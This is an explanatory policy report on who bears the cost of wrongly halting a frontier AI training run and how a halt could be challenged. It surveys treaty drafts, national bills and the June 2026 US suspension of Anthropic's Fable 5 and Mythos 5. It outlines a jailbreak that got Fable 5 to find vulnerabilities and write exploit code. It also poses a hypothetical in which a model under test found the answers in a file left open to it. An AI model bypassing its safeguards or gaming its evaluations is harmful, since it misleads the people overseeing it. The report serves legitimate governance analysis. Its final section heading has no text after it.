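# Compensation, liability and appeal when an international body halts a frontier AI training run

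## What would an international halt order be, and whom would it cost?

An international halt order would be a treaty organisation's binding instruction to stop training an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model. The developer could not resume training until the organisation, or somebody with power to review its decision, allowed it. No organisation has this power as of December 2026, but governments and the UN Secretary-General have begun to ask for international oversight of the most capable models. A body that could stop training would eventually stop a run it should have allowed, or be accused of doing so. Who would lose money as a result, and from whom they could claim it, depends partly on how training works and partly on the legal route an order would take.

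### Training runs, checkpoints and hold points

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models. It lasts weeks or months and occupies a large cluster of specialised chips. The model begins as an enormous set of numbers, called weights. The training software feeds it data in batches, scores its output, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set amount of computation, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips carry out. The paper mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a typical ceiling in regulatory proposals and 10²⁰ FLOP per second as a typical threshold for a cluster's capacity. A cluster of that capacity, running at full speed,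 would reach the ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Real clusters run below full speed, but a regulator who waited for a run to cross such a line could still have very little time to act.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model, containing the weights and the other settings the software needs to resume training. Developers save checkpoints routinely so that they don't have to repeat much work when chips fail. A halt therefore destroys, at worst, the work done since the last save. The developer mostly loses time, although after a long enough halt its methods may have changed so much that it would rather start again than resume.

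Whoever drafts a halt order must also decide whether the developer may test, run or transfer the checkpoint during the halt. The checkpoint is a working model, though unfinished, so if the order only stopped the chips, the developer could still use it or move it to another country and continue training there.

A hold point is a stage, agreed in advance, at which training must pause until a reviewer releases it. The developer can plan for the pause by lining up other work for the chips and writing it into contracts, whereas a halt order comes without warning. If the authority does nothing, training stays stopped at a hold point but continues if no halt order has been issued. A slow reviewer at a hold point can therefore cost a developer as much as a hostile one, without making a decision that anyone could appeal.

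### From the international body to the developer

In an invented case, a Canadian developer rents a cluster in Norway from a data-centre company. Both countries have joined a treaty that lets an international body halt training runs. The body's evaluators test a checkpoint and report an alarming result.

First, the international body decides to halt the run, either by a vote of a council of member states or through an official with delegated authority. The body is the first possible defendant if a developer thinks the decision itself was wrong, but suing it may be difficult because treaty organisations commonly have immunity from suit in national courts.

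The order then goes to Norway, the host state. International bodies normally have no police and no direct authority over a company on a member's territory, so a Norwegian ministry or regulator would have to issue a domestic order using a power it has under Norwegian law. That makes Norway the second possible defendant. The developer might sue in Norwegian courts or, if an investment treaty protects it, bring a claim before arbitrators. Norway would naturally reply that it had no choice. That reply is more plausible if the treaty required Norway to enforce the order within hours, without seeing the evidence, than if Norway could have examined the evidence and asked the body to reconsider.

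The developer comes last. Either it stops the run or the data-centre company cuts it off. The developer still owes rent on the cluster, and it may have promised customers a model by a certain date and told investors about it. Any of them might sue, and the developer would cite the order and whatever contract clause covers government action.

The developer might also bring a claim against an outside evaluator whose test led to the halt, and other tenants of the data centre might have claims if Norwegian officials cut power to the entire building.

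Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could configure hardware so that large clusters can be shut down remotely, or shut down automatically when they exceed a threshold. If the international body controlled the remote shutdown, Norway would no longer carry out the halt, and the developer would lose the defendant that a national court can most easily reach. If the shutdown were fully automatic, there might be no separate decision to halt that particular run. The developer could then challenge only the rule, the meter that counted the operations, or the people who had approved them.

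### Three kinds of wrong order

An *unlawful order* is one made outside the issuer's powers or in breach of its procedure. For example, if the treaty requires a council vote but the body's director, alarmed by the evaluators' report, signs the order alone, the order is unlawful regardless of what the model can do.

An *order mistaken when made* is within the issuer's powers but not justified by the evidence available at the time. Suppose the evaluators report that the checkpoint can plan the production of a nerve agent, and the council follows its procedures in voting for a halt based on that report. Nobody read the evaluators' logs before the vote, where it was recorded that the model had found the test answers in a file left accessible to it.

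An *order unnecessary in hindsight* is one that was justified when made but that later evidence shows was not needed. Suppose the evaluators leave no stray files behind and use the best method available at the time. Four months later, chemists examine the model's plans and find that none of them would work.

A dangerous-capability test that later proves faulty can therefore produce either of the last two kinds, depending on whether a competent person could have found the fault before the vote. Much of the dispute over a real halt would probably be about that question, and both sides would want the body's record of what it knew, and when, as evidence.

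The developer's claim depends on whether the order was unlawful, mistaken, or unnecessary only in hindsight. If it was unlawful, a court can compare the issuer's actions with what the rules allowed, set the order aside, and treat the breach as the basis of a claim for losses. If it was mistaken, judges or arbitrators have to second-guess a technical judgment, so the result depends on how much error they will forgive. If it was unnecessary only in hindsight, nobody was at fault, so the developer is paid only if a law or agreement provides for compensation without fault.

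Real cases would be less clear-cut. An unlawful order can stop a dangerous model. If the council would have voted for the same halt on Monday, the director's signing alone on Saturday made the developer lose two days of training, not four months. The fault may also lie at only one step, for example if the Norwegian regulator enforced the body's sound order against the wrong cluster.

Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer that the treaty's trigger be a ceiling on computation rather than a test of dangerous capabilities, because they think such tests cannot catch failures nobody has thought of. They concede that computation is only an indirect proxy for risk, and that better algorithms would soon make any fixed ceiling out of date. Under a pure ceiling, the council would not need to find that a model was dangerous. If a halted model turned out to be harmless, its developer could not argue that the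 order was mistaken when it was made unless somebody had miscounted the operations. Such a simple rule would probably lead to more halts that look unnecessary in hindsight, and those are the cases in which the developer's claim is weakest.

Some orders might never be classified, because a successful halt leaves no finished model to examine. Later evidence has to come from the checkpoint or from a similar model that someone else went on to train. An order that forbade all testing of the checkpoint would block the most direct way of finding out that the halt had been unnecessary.

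### What a halt would cost, in kind

A halt order would impose losses on the developer first and then on others. Some of these losses can be documented with invoices, while others can only be estimated by comparison with what would have happened had the run continued.

| Loss | Who bears it first | What can be measured | What is speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips and power | Developer or data-centre owner | Rent, depreciation and minimum power charges, less the value of any other work the chips did | Whether the developer could have found more such work |
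| Contracts | Developer, suppliers, customers | Penalties, refunds, cancellation fees | Deals that nobody had yet signed |
| Staff | Developer and employees | Wages for idle time, cost of replacing people who leave | What the departed staff would have achieved |
| Delay against rivals | Developer | Days lost | Sales and standing lost because a rival released first |
| Harm to customers | Businesses and public bodies counting on the model | Cost of switching to a substitute | Benefits of a model that never appeared |
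| Harm to investors | Shareholders and lenders | Missed payments, falls in share price | How much of a fall the order caused |

Chips that stop training one model can often train another or serve existing ones, so a claim under the first row should subtract what they earned from that work. An order covering the whole cluster would cost far more than one covering a single run on it.

Delay against rivals is likely to be the loss that matters most to developers, and it is also the hardest to prove. A tribunal would have to assume that the run would have succeeded, that the finished model would have beaten its competitors, and that customers would have paid for the difference until somebody caught up. The loss also depends on who else had to stop. An order against one developer gives its rivals a lead, while an order against every run above a threshold leaves the ranking roughly as it was, though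 a company days from finishing loses more than one that had barely begun. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a related point when he said that voluntary pauses will not solve the problem if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

In June 2026 the US government issued a directive blocking foreign nationals from two models of the American developer Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The European AI Forum, an industry group, called the directive a reminder of Europe's dependence on American providers in its press release *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), and demanded an immediate summit on the subject. The directive suddenly cut off customers abroad from existing models, whereas a halted training run deprives customers of a model they only expected to get. Claims for that kind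 of loss are usually harder to win unless a contract backs them.

The investors' row overlaps with the others because a company's shares are worth less when it loses money. A scheme that paid the company in full and then paid its shareholders for the fall in price would pay for the same loss twice.

### Which international bodies exist, and what they can do

In September 2026 a group of national leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version on the Finnish president's website, dated 21 September, carries names from 20 countries and the European Commission. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported a count of 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The leaders want mandatory testing before deployment, when most or all of the training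 is over. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Even the strongest of these powers, convening states, would not allow the institution to halt a training run. Any order to stop would have to come from the states at the meeting.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is further along as an institution but no closer to a power to halt training runs, because none of its functions would let it order a developer to stop. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, lists its functions, all civilian: matching supply and demand among members, building capacity, coordinating strategies and technical standards,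 encouraging joint scientific and open-source work, promoting global governance in step with the UN, and cooperating with other organisations.

Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO might one day produce binding rules, which would make its voting arrangements important. The council decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, so the others could outvote a host state. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and two of those three members would make a quorum. By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China was the first of them to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

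The UN has a scientific panel that assesses evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where states discuss it. Nighat Dad, a former member of the panel, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that only a few AI companies and the states where they are based can slow development. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that US President Donald Trump and several technology executives reached an agreement in September that dealt mainly with self-regulation.

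The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published on 10 November, is the document that comes closest to dealing with stopping a run. Nine governments signed it, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan, as did nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign. The developers commit to building mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use", and the signatories leave oversight to national authorities. Applied to the Norwegian example, the declaration provides for a developer that can stop a run and a national regulator that oversees it, but no international body above them.

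The governments that signed in Paris also recognise a need for clearer rules on who is responsible for large-scale damage, to protect the people harmed and give AI companies legal certainty. They make no provision for a developer that loses money because an authority stopped it by mistake. Guterres also spoke to the Security Council on 24 November about holding the makers of AI to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A day earlier, at a summit in Barbados, he had asked states to agree on a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

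## What do current proposals say about challenging a halt?

Researchers have been writing model treaties on advanced AI since at least 2023, and the drafters of the framework that Guterres asked for can borrow from them. The published treaties discussed below all include some power to stop training, but they contain much less on what a developer or host state can do if it thinks that power was used wrongly.

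The two most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. One draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, wrote the other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

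The drafts share their article numbers and much of their wording, but they put different bodies in charge. In the book draft, a new International Superintelligence Agency answers to an Executive Council of 15 states. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the treaty's members elect the other ten. Scher and colleagues' draft creates a Coalition Technical Body, whose Executive Council at first includes only the United States and China.

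### Permission to train

Both drafts ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a tenth of the ceiling Al Ramiah and colleagues gave as typical, and Scher and colleagues note that it is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Most frontier training runs would therefore be illegal from the start, so their developers would have no halt order to appeal and could object only to the treaty itself. The pause power matters for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and for any larger run that the body exempts as safe, such as one for medical technology.

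Under Article IV, the host state must report these runs before they start. It hands over the training code and an estimate of the computation, and it gives the body's staff supervised access to the data. In the book draft, the agency then has 30 days to respond, and silence counts as approval. But the agency can give notice, as often as it likes, that it needs more time. A state may appeal against "excessive delays" to the agency's director or the Executive Council.

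The book draft expressly provides only one appeal against the agency, to its director over excessive delay, and it is a weak one. The draft does not define excessive delay or set a deadline for an answer, and the director manages the staff responsible for the delay. The developer cannot bring the appeal.

Scher and colleagues drop even this. They make the start of every monitored run a hold point, where training cannot begin until an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the facility, approve the run in writing. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes, and a failure to respond counts as a refusal.

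Delay matters a great deal at this scale because the training runs are short. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster with the power of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip) would reach the 10²⁴ limit in 1.2 days, and one a tenth that size in under 12 days. A 30-day review could easily take longer than the training, so many developers would benefit more from being able to appeal a slow review than a pause.

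### The pause order

Once a run is under way, the body may monitor it and ask for checkpoints. If monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can order a pause of that run or a whole class of runs until it considers it safe to continue. The clause, which is nearly identical in both drafts, doesn't require anyone to hear the developer first or give written reasons, and it sets no expiry date for the order.

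The clause also sets a harder test for restarting a run than for stopping one. The body can stop a run because it is worried, but can let it resume only if it is safe. In the nerve-agent case from the previous section, the evaluators' logs showed that the model had found the test answers. Those logs would remove the reason for the alarm but would not show that the model was safe, so the body could keep withholding permission without breaking any rule, even after learning that the halt was a mistake.

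Under Article III, the head of the technical body may change the FLOP thresholds at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Rules that affect every developer are therefore reviewed within a month, but an order against a single developer may never be reviewed. Adding a one-sentence expiry clause to Article IV would fix this.

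How restrictions should end is a generally neglected question. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Everyone can tell when a fixed period is over, but the end date has nothing to do with whether the danger has passed. An expert panel might track the danger better, but governments could dispute its verdict. Finke is writing about a limit on all AI development, but the same trade-off applies to halting a single run. Finke also expects some actors to work to keep a restriction in place after it is no longer needed, and a halted developer's rivals would probably be among them.

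Finke recommends a fixed period for the treaty as a whole, after which an organisation founded at the start specifies the conditions for safe development. A version for a single run might be a halt order that lapses on a set date unless the body has told the developer by then what to demonstrate.

In Scher and colleagues' draft, each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, this provision would let the United States or China cancel a pause on the day the body issued it. An American developer would lobby its own government, but the Canadian company training in Norway, from the previous section's example, would have to persuade one of these two foreign governments to act for it. The book draft has no such veto, so the company would need to persuade a majority of the Council.

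### Taking a pause to the Executive Council

Article XI covers disputes, and only states can raise a concern under it. Suppose the Canadian company's run is small enough to be legal, but the agency pauses it and the company is sure this is a mistake. The company has to persuade Norway or Canada to take up its case, and either government may have reasons to stay on good terms with the agency.

Suppose Norway agrees to help. Under Article XI, a state with a concern notifies the "Requested Party", which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. But the Requested Party is another state, typically one suspected of breaking the treaty, and Norway's dispute is with the agency. Norway could still try this process, since a state may raise any concern about how the treaty works in practice, but the deadlines would not bind the agency.

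If the matter remains unresolved, Norway may ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate, but neither draft gives the Council a deadline for ruling. The drafters chose five days for the reply because the ten days in the chemical weapons treaty seemed too slow for software, and they suspect that even five may be too long. Scher and colleagues hope the process will be fast enough for states to await a ruling before they act on their own, but a deadline for the reply does not ensure that by itself.

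Article XI's remedies also do little for a government that thinks the agency has been overcautious, though they work reasonably well for one that suspects its neighbour of cheating. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the forceful measures in Article XII. All of these are measures against a state that has trained too much. The Council might use its general power of oversight to tell the agency to let the run resume, but Article XI does not list that among the outcomes.

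MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the Executive Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". It is hard to see how the Council could serve as one in a dispute between the United States and China while those two countries are its only members and must decide by consensus. The problem in Norway's case is that the Council would be reviewing a body that it supervises and whose head it appointed.

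An outside court would help, but neither draft provides for one. The International Court of Justice comes up only in the drafters' commentary. For example, in the notes to Article XI on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the drafters mention that the chemical weapons treaty encourages its members to use the court, but they did not include this in the article itself.

### What happens to a state that disobeys

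Norway would be unwise to test a disputed pause by ignoring it and arguing its case when the authorities come to enforce it, as people sometimes do with disputed orders. Under Article II, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the limits in Article IV is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence, and this presumption would arguably apply to a run that continued in defiance of a pause.

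Article XII allows any member state with "credible evidence" of such a project to take "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging the project by cyberattack, seizing the chips and, at the extreme, bombing the data centre. They are meant as a last resort, and except in an emergency a state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The other members promise not to retaliate.

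A state that takes a Protective Action, which could include bombing a data centre, must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will end. The developer of a paused run is not entitled to any of this information.

The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond with the measures in Article XI, which do not include reparations. The review is even weaker in Scher and colleagues' version, because the Council decides by consensus and the United States would have to vote for any finding against itself.

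### Money for chips, but not for lost time

Neither draft offers compensation in its articles on training, disputes and Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues discuss payment only for hardware. Their agreement would move almost all large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. They suggest that governments could buy chips, subsidise electricity for owners who cooperate, and pay a reduced price for broken chips. They also note that the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays compensation.

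It isn't surprising that both drafts stop there, since their preamble refers to the deaths of all people, and a developer's lost weeks will seem minor to anyone who expects that. But the drafts provide for paying chip owners in order to give them a reason to come forward, and the same reasoning applies to training. A developer that sees something alarming in its own checkpoint, and expects to bear the full cost of a halt, has a reason to keep quiet.

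### Two other treaty drafts

Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a simpler approach. The treaty creates no international body at the start, and its members only promise to negotiate one. States halt training runs themselves. Each must prepare an emergency plan and show that it can stop a run before, or immediately after, the run crosses 10²⁴ FLOP. If states disagree about what the treaty means, they negotiate or choose another peaceful method. The treaty sets no deadline for settling these disputes, provides no judge and gives companies no role.

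Although Miotti's treaty is older and less detailed than MIRI's drafts, it might leave a developer better off. A national court can review a purely national halt if the country's law allows it, and nothing in the treaty prevents that. The treaty raises its own compensation problem, however, because it requires states to test their emergency plans at regular intervals. A realistic test might stop a real run, and the developer would then lose money even though nobody suspected it of anything.

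*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals of this kind and makes its own. Auditors would examine any model above a set amount of computation, along with its developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A challenge to such a pause would probably focus on the audit.

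The developer could dispute the test results on several grounds. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in how testers word their questions can significantly alter a model's results, and that the UK's institute does not think such tests can certify a model as safe. They also report the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since a model may answer hard biology questions without being able to help a novice build a weapon.

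Whether unreliable safety tests help or hurt a developer's appeal depends on who has the burden of proof. If the authority must prove danger, a test result alone will often be too little, and the developer should win. Miotti and Wasil, in another paper that Scholefield and colleagues discuss, instead want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", which the same tests can't provide. While the science stays this weak, whoever has the burden of proof will lose most appeals. MIRI's pause clause implicitly puts that burden on the developer, since training stays stopped until the body is satisfied.

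### National designs

American proposals for domestic law focus more on procedure, partly because they respond to the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) sets out the most exact timetable. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of advanced models. If a threat were credible and acute, the agency would have 72 hours to conduct an emergency review and could then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would check the finding, and the agency would have to produce a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, and the courts would review the result.

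Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the chips stay off if an inspector does nothing, whereas under Rasser's proposal the order lapses after 30 days if the agency does nothing. Rasser's rule protects developers from slow officials, but an overworked agency could release a dangerous model by missing a deadline. This risk is real because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US testing office that Rasser would build on, has roughly 30 staff, and Rasser himself says it cannot do the job as it stands. He also does not address developers that stall. The 30-day limit gives them a strong reason to hand over their logs slowly, so the clock would have to stop while the agency waited for them.

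An international body would need to adapt the timetable before using it for training runs. Rasser defends the 72 hours on the grounds that the agency would only be checking a specific claim against results it already had from a 30-day pre-release review. A half-trained model has had no such review. To issue emergency orders quickly, the body would have to test earlier checkpoints routinely, which would require hold points.

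Rasser would also let the agency respond more mildly, with a patch and monitoring for a narrow flaw and restricted access for a more worrying one. Something similar should be possible for training. For example, the body might let a run continue under closer observation, which would cost the developer far less than a halt and give it less reason to appeal.

According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* summary, Representative Jay Obernolte's bill before Congress would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill treats a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The largest developers would have to retain licensed private verifiers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic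 risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

The bill, which the Office of Rep. Trahan published in July, would require verifiers to send their regular assessment reports to the developer and the government at the same time. The reports must describe the verifiers' methods and any limits on what they were able to examine. A developer that later faced an emergency order would therefore already have part of the evidence it needed to contest the order.

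Other proposals each concentrate on a single safeguard. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let the government intervene when a threat outpaces existing safety standards, "subject to prompt judicial review". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that officials make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend public access to a model, and send that finding to committees of Congress within 48 hours. That test makes sense for a product with millions of users, but it would make almost any training halt impossible, because an unfinished model has no users and has usually harmed nobody yet.

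Only one of these proposals offers compensation. The Center for AI Policy (2025), a research group in Washington, announced a model bill called the Responsible AI Act, whose emergency powers include "provisions for compensating innocent parties". The announcement does not define "innocent". The term might cover only bystanders, such as the other tenants of a data centre that lost its power, or it might also cover any developer that had followed the rules. In the second case, a developer could receive compensation even after a justified halt, since a company can obey every rule and still produce a dangerous model.

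### Do repeated appeals guard against the wrong error?

One objection to all these safeguards is that they protect against the less serious mistake. A wrongful halt leaves expensive chips idle for some weeks, whereas wrongly lifting a halt might cause irreversible harm. Each extra round of appeal makes a wrongful halt less likely to stand, but it also makes it more likely that a justified halt is lifted, because the developer needs to win only one of its appeals.

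As a hypothetical example, suppose a reviewer lifts the halt on 60 percent of the harmless runs that are appealed, but also mistakenly lifts it on 5 percent of the dangerous ones. Suppose too that each new reviewer decides independently.

| Appeals allowed | Harmless runs freed | Dangerous runs freed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 2 | 84% | about 10% |
| 3 | about 94% | about 14% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first appeal. The third frees only about another 10 percent of the harmless runs, yet it adds almost as much danger as the first. Real reviewers would read the same file and tend to repeat one another's mistakes, so later appeals would probably free fewer harmless runs and add less danger than these figures suggest. On these assumptions, the objection is a good argument against a third appeal but a much weaker one against the first. Whether even the first is worth having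 depends on how many halted runs are dangerous and how dangerous they are. Someone who shares MIRI's fears will think 5 percent is far too high.

Proposals usually appeal to due process. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that "a developer cannot meaningfully challenge a determination it does not understand." It calls for a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning, a specified way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to another government authority. It treats these as the minimum that regulated companies get in other fields, including pharmaceuticals and aviation.

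The objection applies mainly to the appeal itself. Written reasons and a stated way to end the halt add almost no danger because they do not restart any chips, and they might expose a faulty test within days. An appeal is riskier, but drafters can limit that risk by allowing only one and by letting the international body appeal against a release on the same terms as the developer appeals against a halt.

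Even someone who cares only about safety also has a reason to want some outside review. Scher and colleagues would let an inspector from either of two rival powers block a run in the other's territory. A government that expected its rival to abuse that power might never sign, and a treaty without the United States or China would stop very few of the runs that matter.

The table compares the proposals that set out a dispute procedure or promise compensation.

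| Proposal | Who may challenge a halt | Before whom | By when | Who pays if the halt was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft | States only; the one express appeal is against slow approval | The agency's director or the Executive Council | Five days for another state's reply; no date for a ruling | Nobody |
| Scher and colleagues | States only; the US and China can also veto | The Executive Council | Five days for another state's reply; no date for a ruling | Nobody, though governments may pay for chips |
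| Miotti | States only | Negotiation, or another peaceful method the states choose | No date | Nobody |
| Rasser | Presumably the developer | US courts | No date for the court; the order lapses without a written determination within 30 days | Nobody |
| Center for AI Policy | Not covered in the announcement | Not covered in the announcement | Not covered in the announcement | "Innocent parties" receive compensation; the announcement names no payer |

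## What happened when the US government had two AI models switched off?

In June 2026, a US Commerce Department directive imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which took both offline worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. Officials had rarely stopped a frontier AI system before over a safety concern that its developer disputed. The case differs from an international halt to a training run because a national government imposed the controls and they applied to finished models.

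### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

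Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Rasser describes a 24-hour scramble that ended with the order.

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It immediately needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The rule covered people abroad, foreigners in the United States without permanent residence, and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

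The letter contained no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says the administration first asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both his account and Anthropic's. If Sacks is right, the letter was less of a surprise than it looked, although an informal request still gives a company no written case to answer.

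### How Anthropic got the models back

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. Over the next two weeks, the company reviewed Amazon's report with the government and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

Commerce eased the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The letter dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

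Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic's own list of commitments also includes expanded access to some models for government testers before release, and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.

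It is hard to tell how much Anthropic committed to because of the order, since it was already cooperating with government testers and describes some of the commitments as a continuation of that work. But the company was negotiating while its newest product was offline, and its list of commitments has no end date.

### Was the order justified?

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. The worry had some basis. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of filters. An official who heard from a credible source that the filters had a hole, and could not tell how large it was, might reasonably have wanted a shutdown before finding out.

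Anthropic replied that the hole was tiny. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the test, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code. It argued that if governments recalled models over findings this narrow, no frontier developer could release anything new. Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power to block unsafe models, but did not object to the government having that power.

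Anthropic had a lot to gain from these test results, but they are more specific than anything the government has published. The company also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Rasser says it is still unclear whether any third party validated Amazon's findings before the order. If nobody did, the order was probably a mistake when it was made, as well as unnecessary in hindsight. Running the same requests through a few rival models would have been fairly quick, and would have shown that switching off Fable 5 took very little away from an attacker. The government may have had other, secret evidence, though. And if Anthropic did refuse to fix a flaw that it then fixed in about two weeks, it bears some of the blame for the shutdown.

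Political conflict between the government and Anthropic made the order harder to trust. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities. An order that pleases a developer's opponents may still be sound, but it is very difficult to tell whether it is sound or vindictive when officials give no reasons.

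### Did export law allow it?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, but had never used one this broadly.

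Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreigners from all countries. He also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology.

The larger doubt is whether using a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's servers, involves an export at all. US law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If an American company hands controlled technology to a French engineer in Boston, that counts as an export to France. But the company has to *release* the technology, and a person using Fable 5 only sends a prompt and receives an answer, without seeing the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has said in past guidance that potential access to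 technology is not in itself a release, and has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the replies, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the rules already cover a similar case in ordinary software. Engineers can, with a lot of work, recover a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

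Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is less critical of the government and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. On one theory, some of a model's answers count as controlled technology, for example those that help someone develop tools for cyberattacks. That theory supports an order against particular kinds of answer much better than one against all foreign use of two models. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it already.

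If the critics are right, the order was unlawful.

### A customer sues

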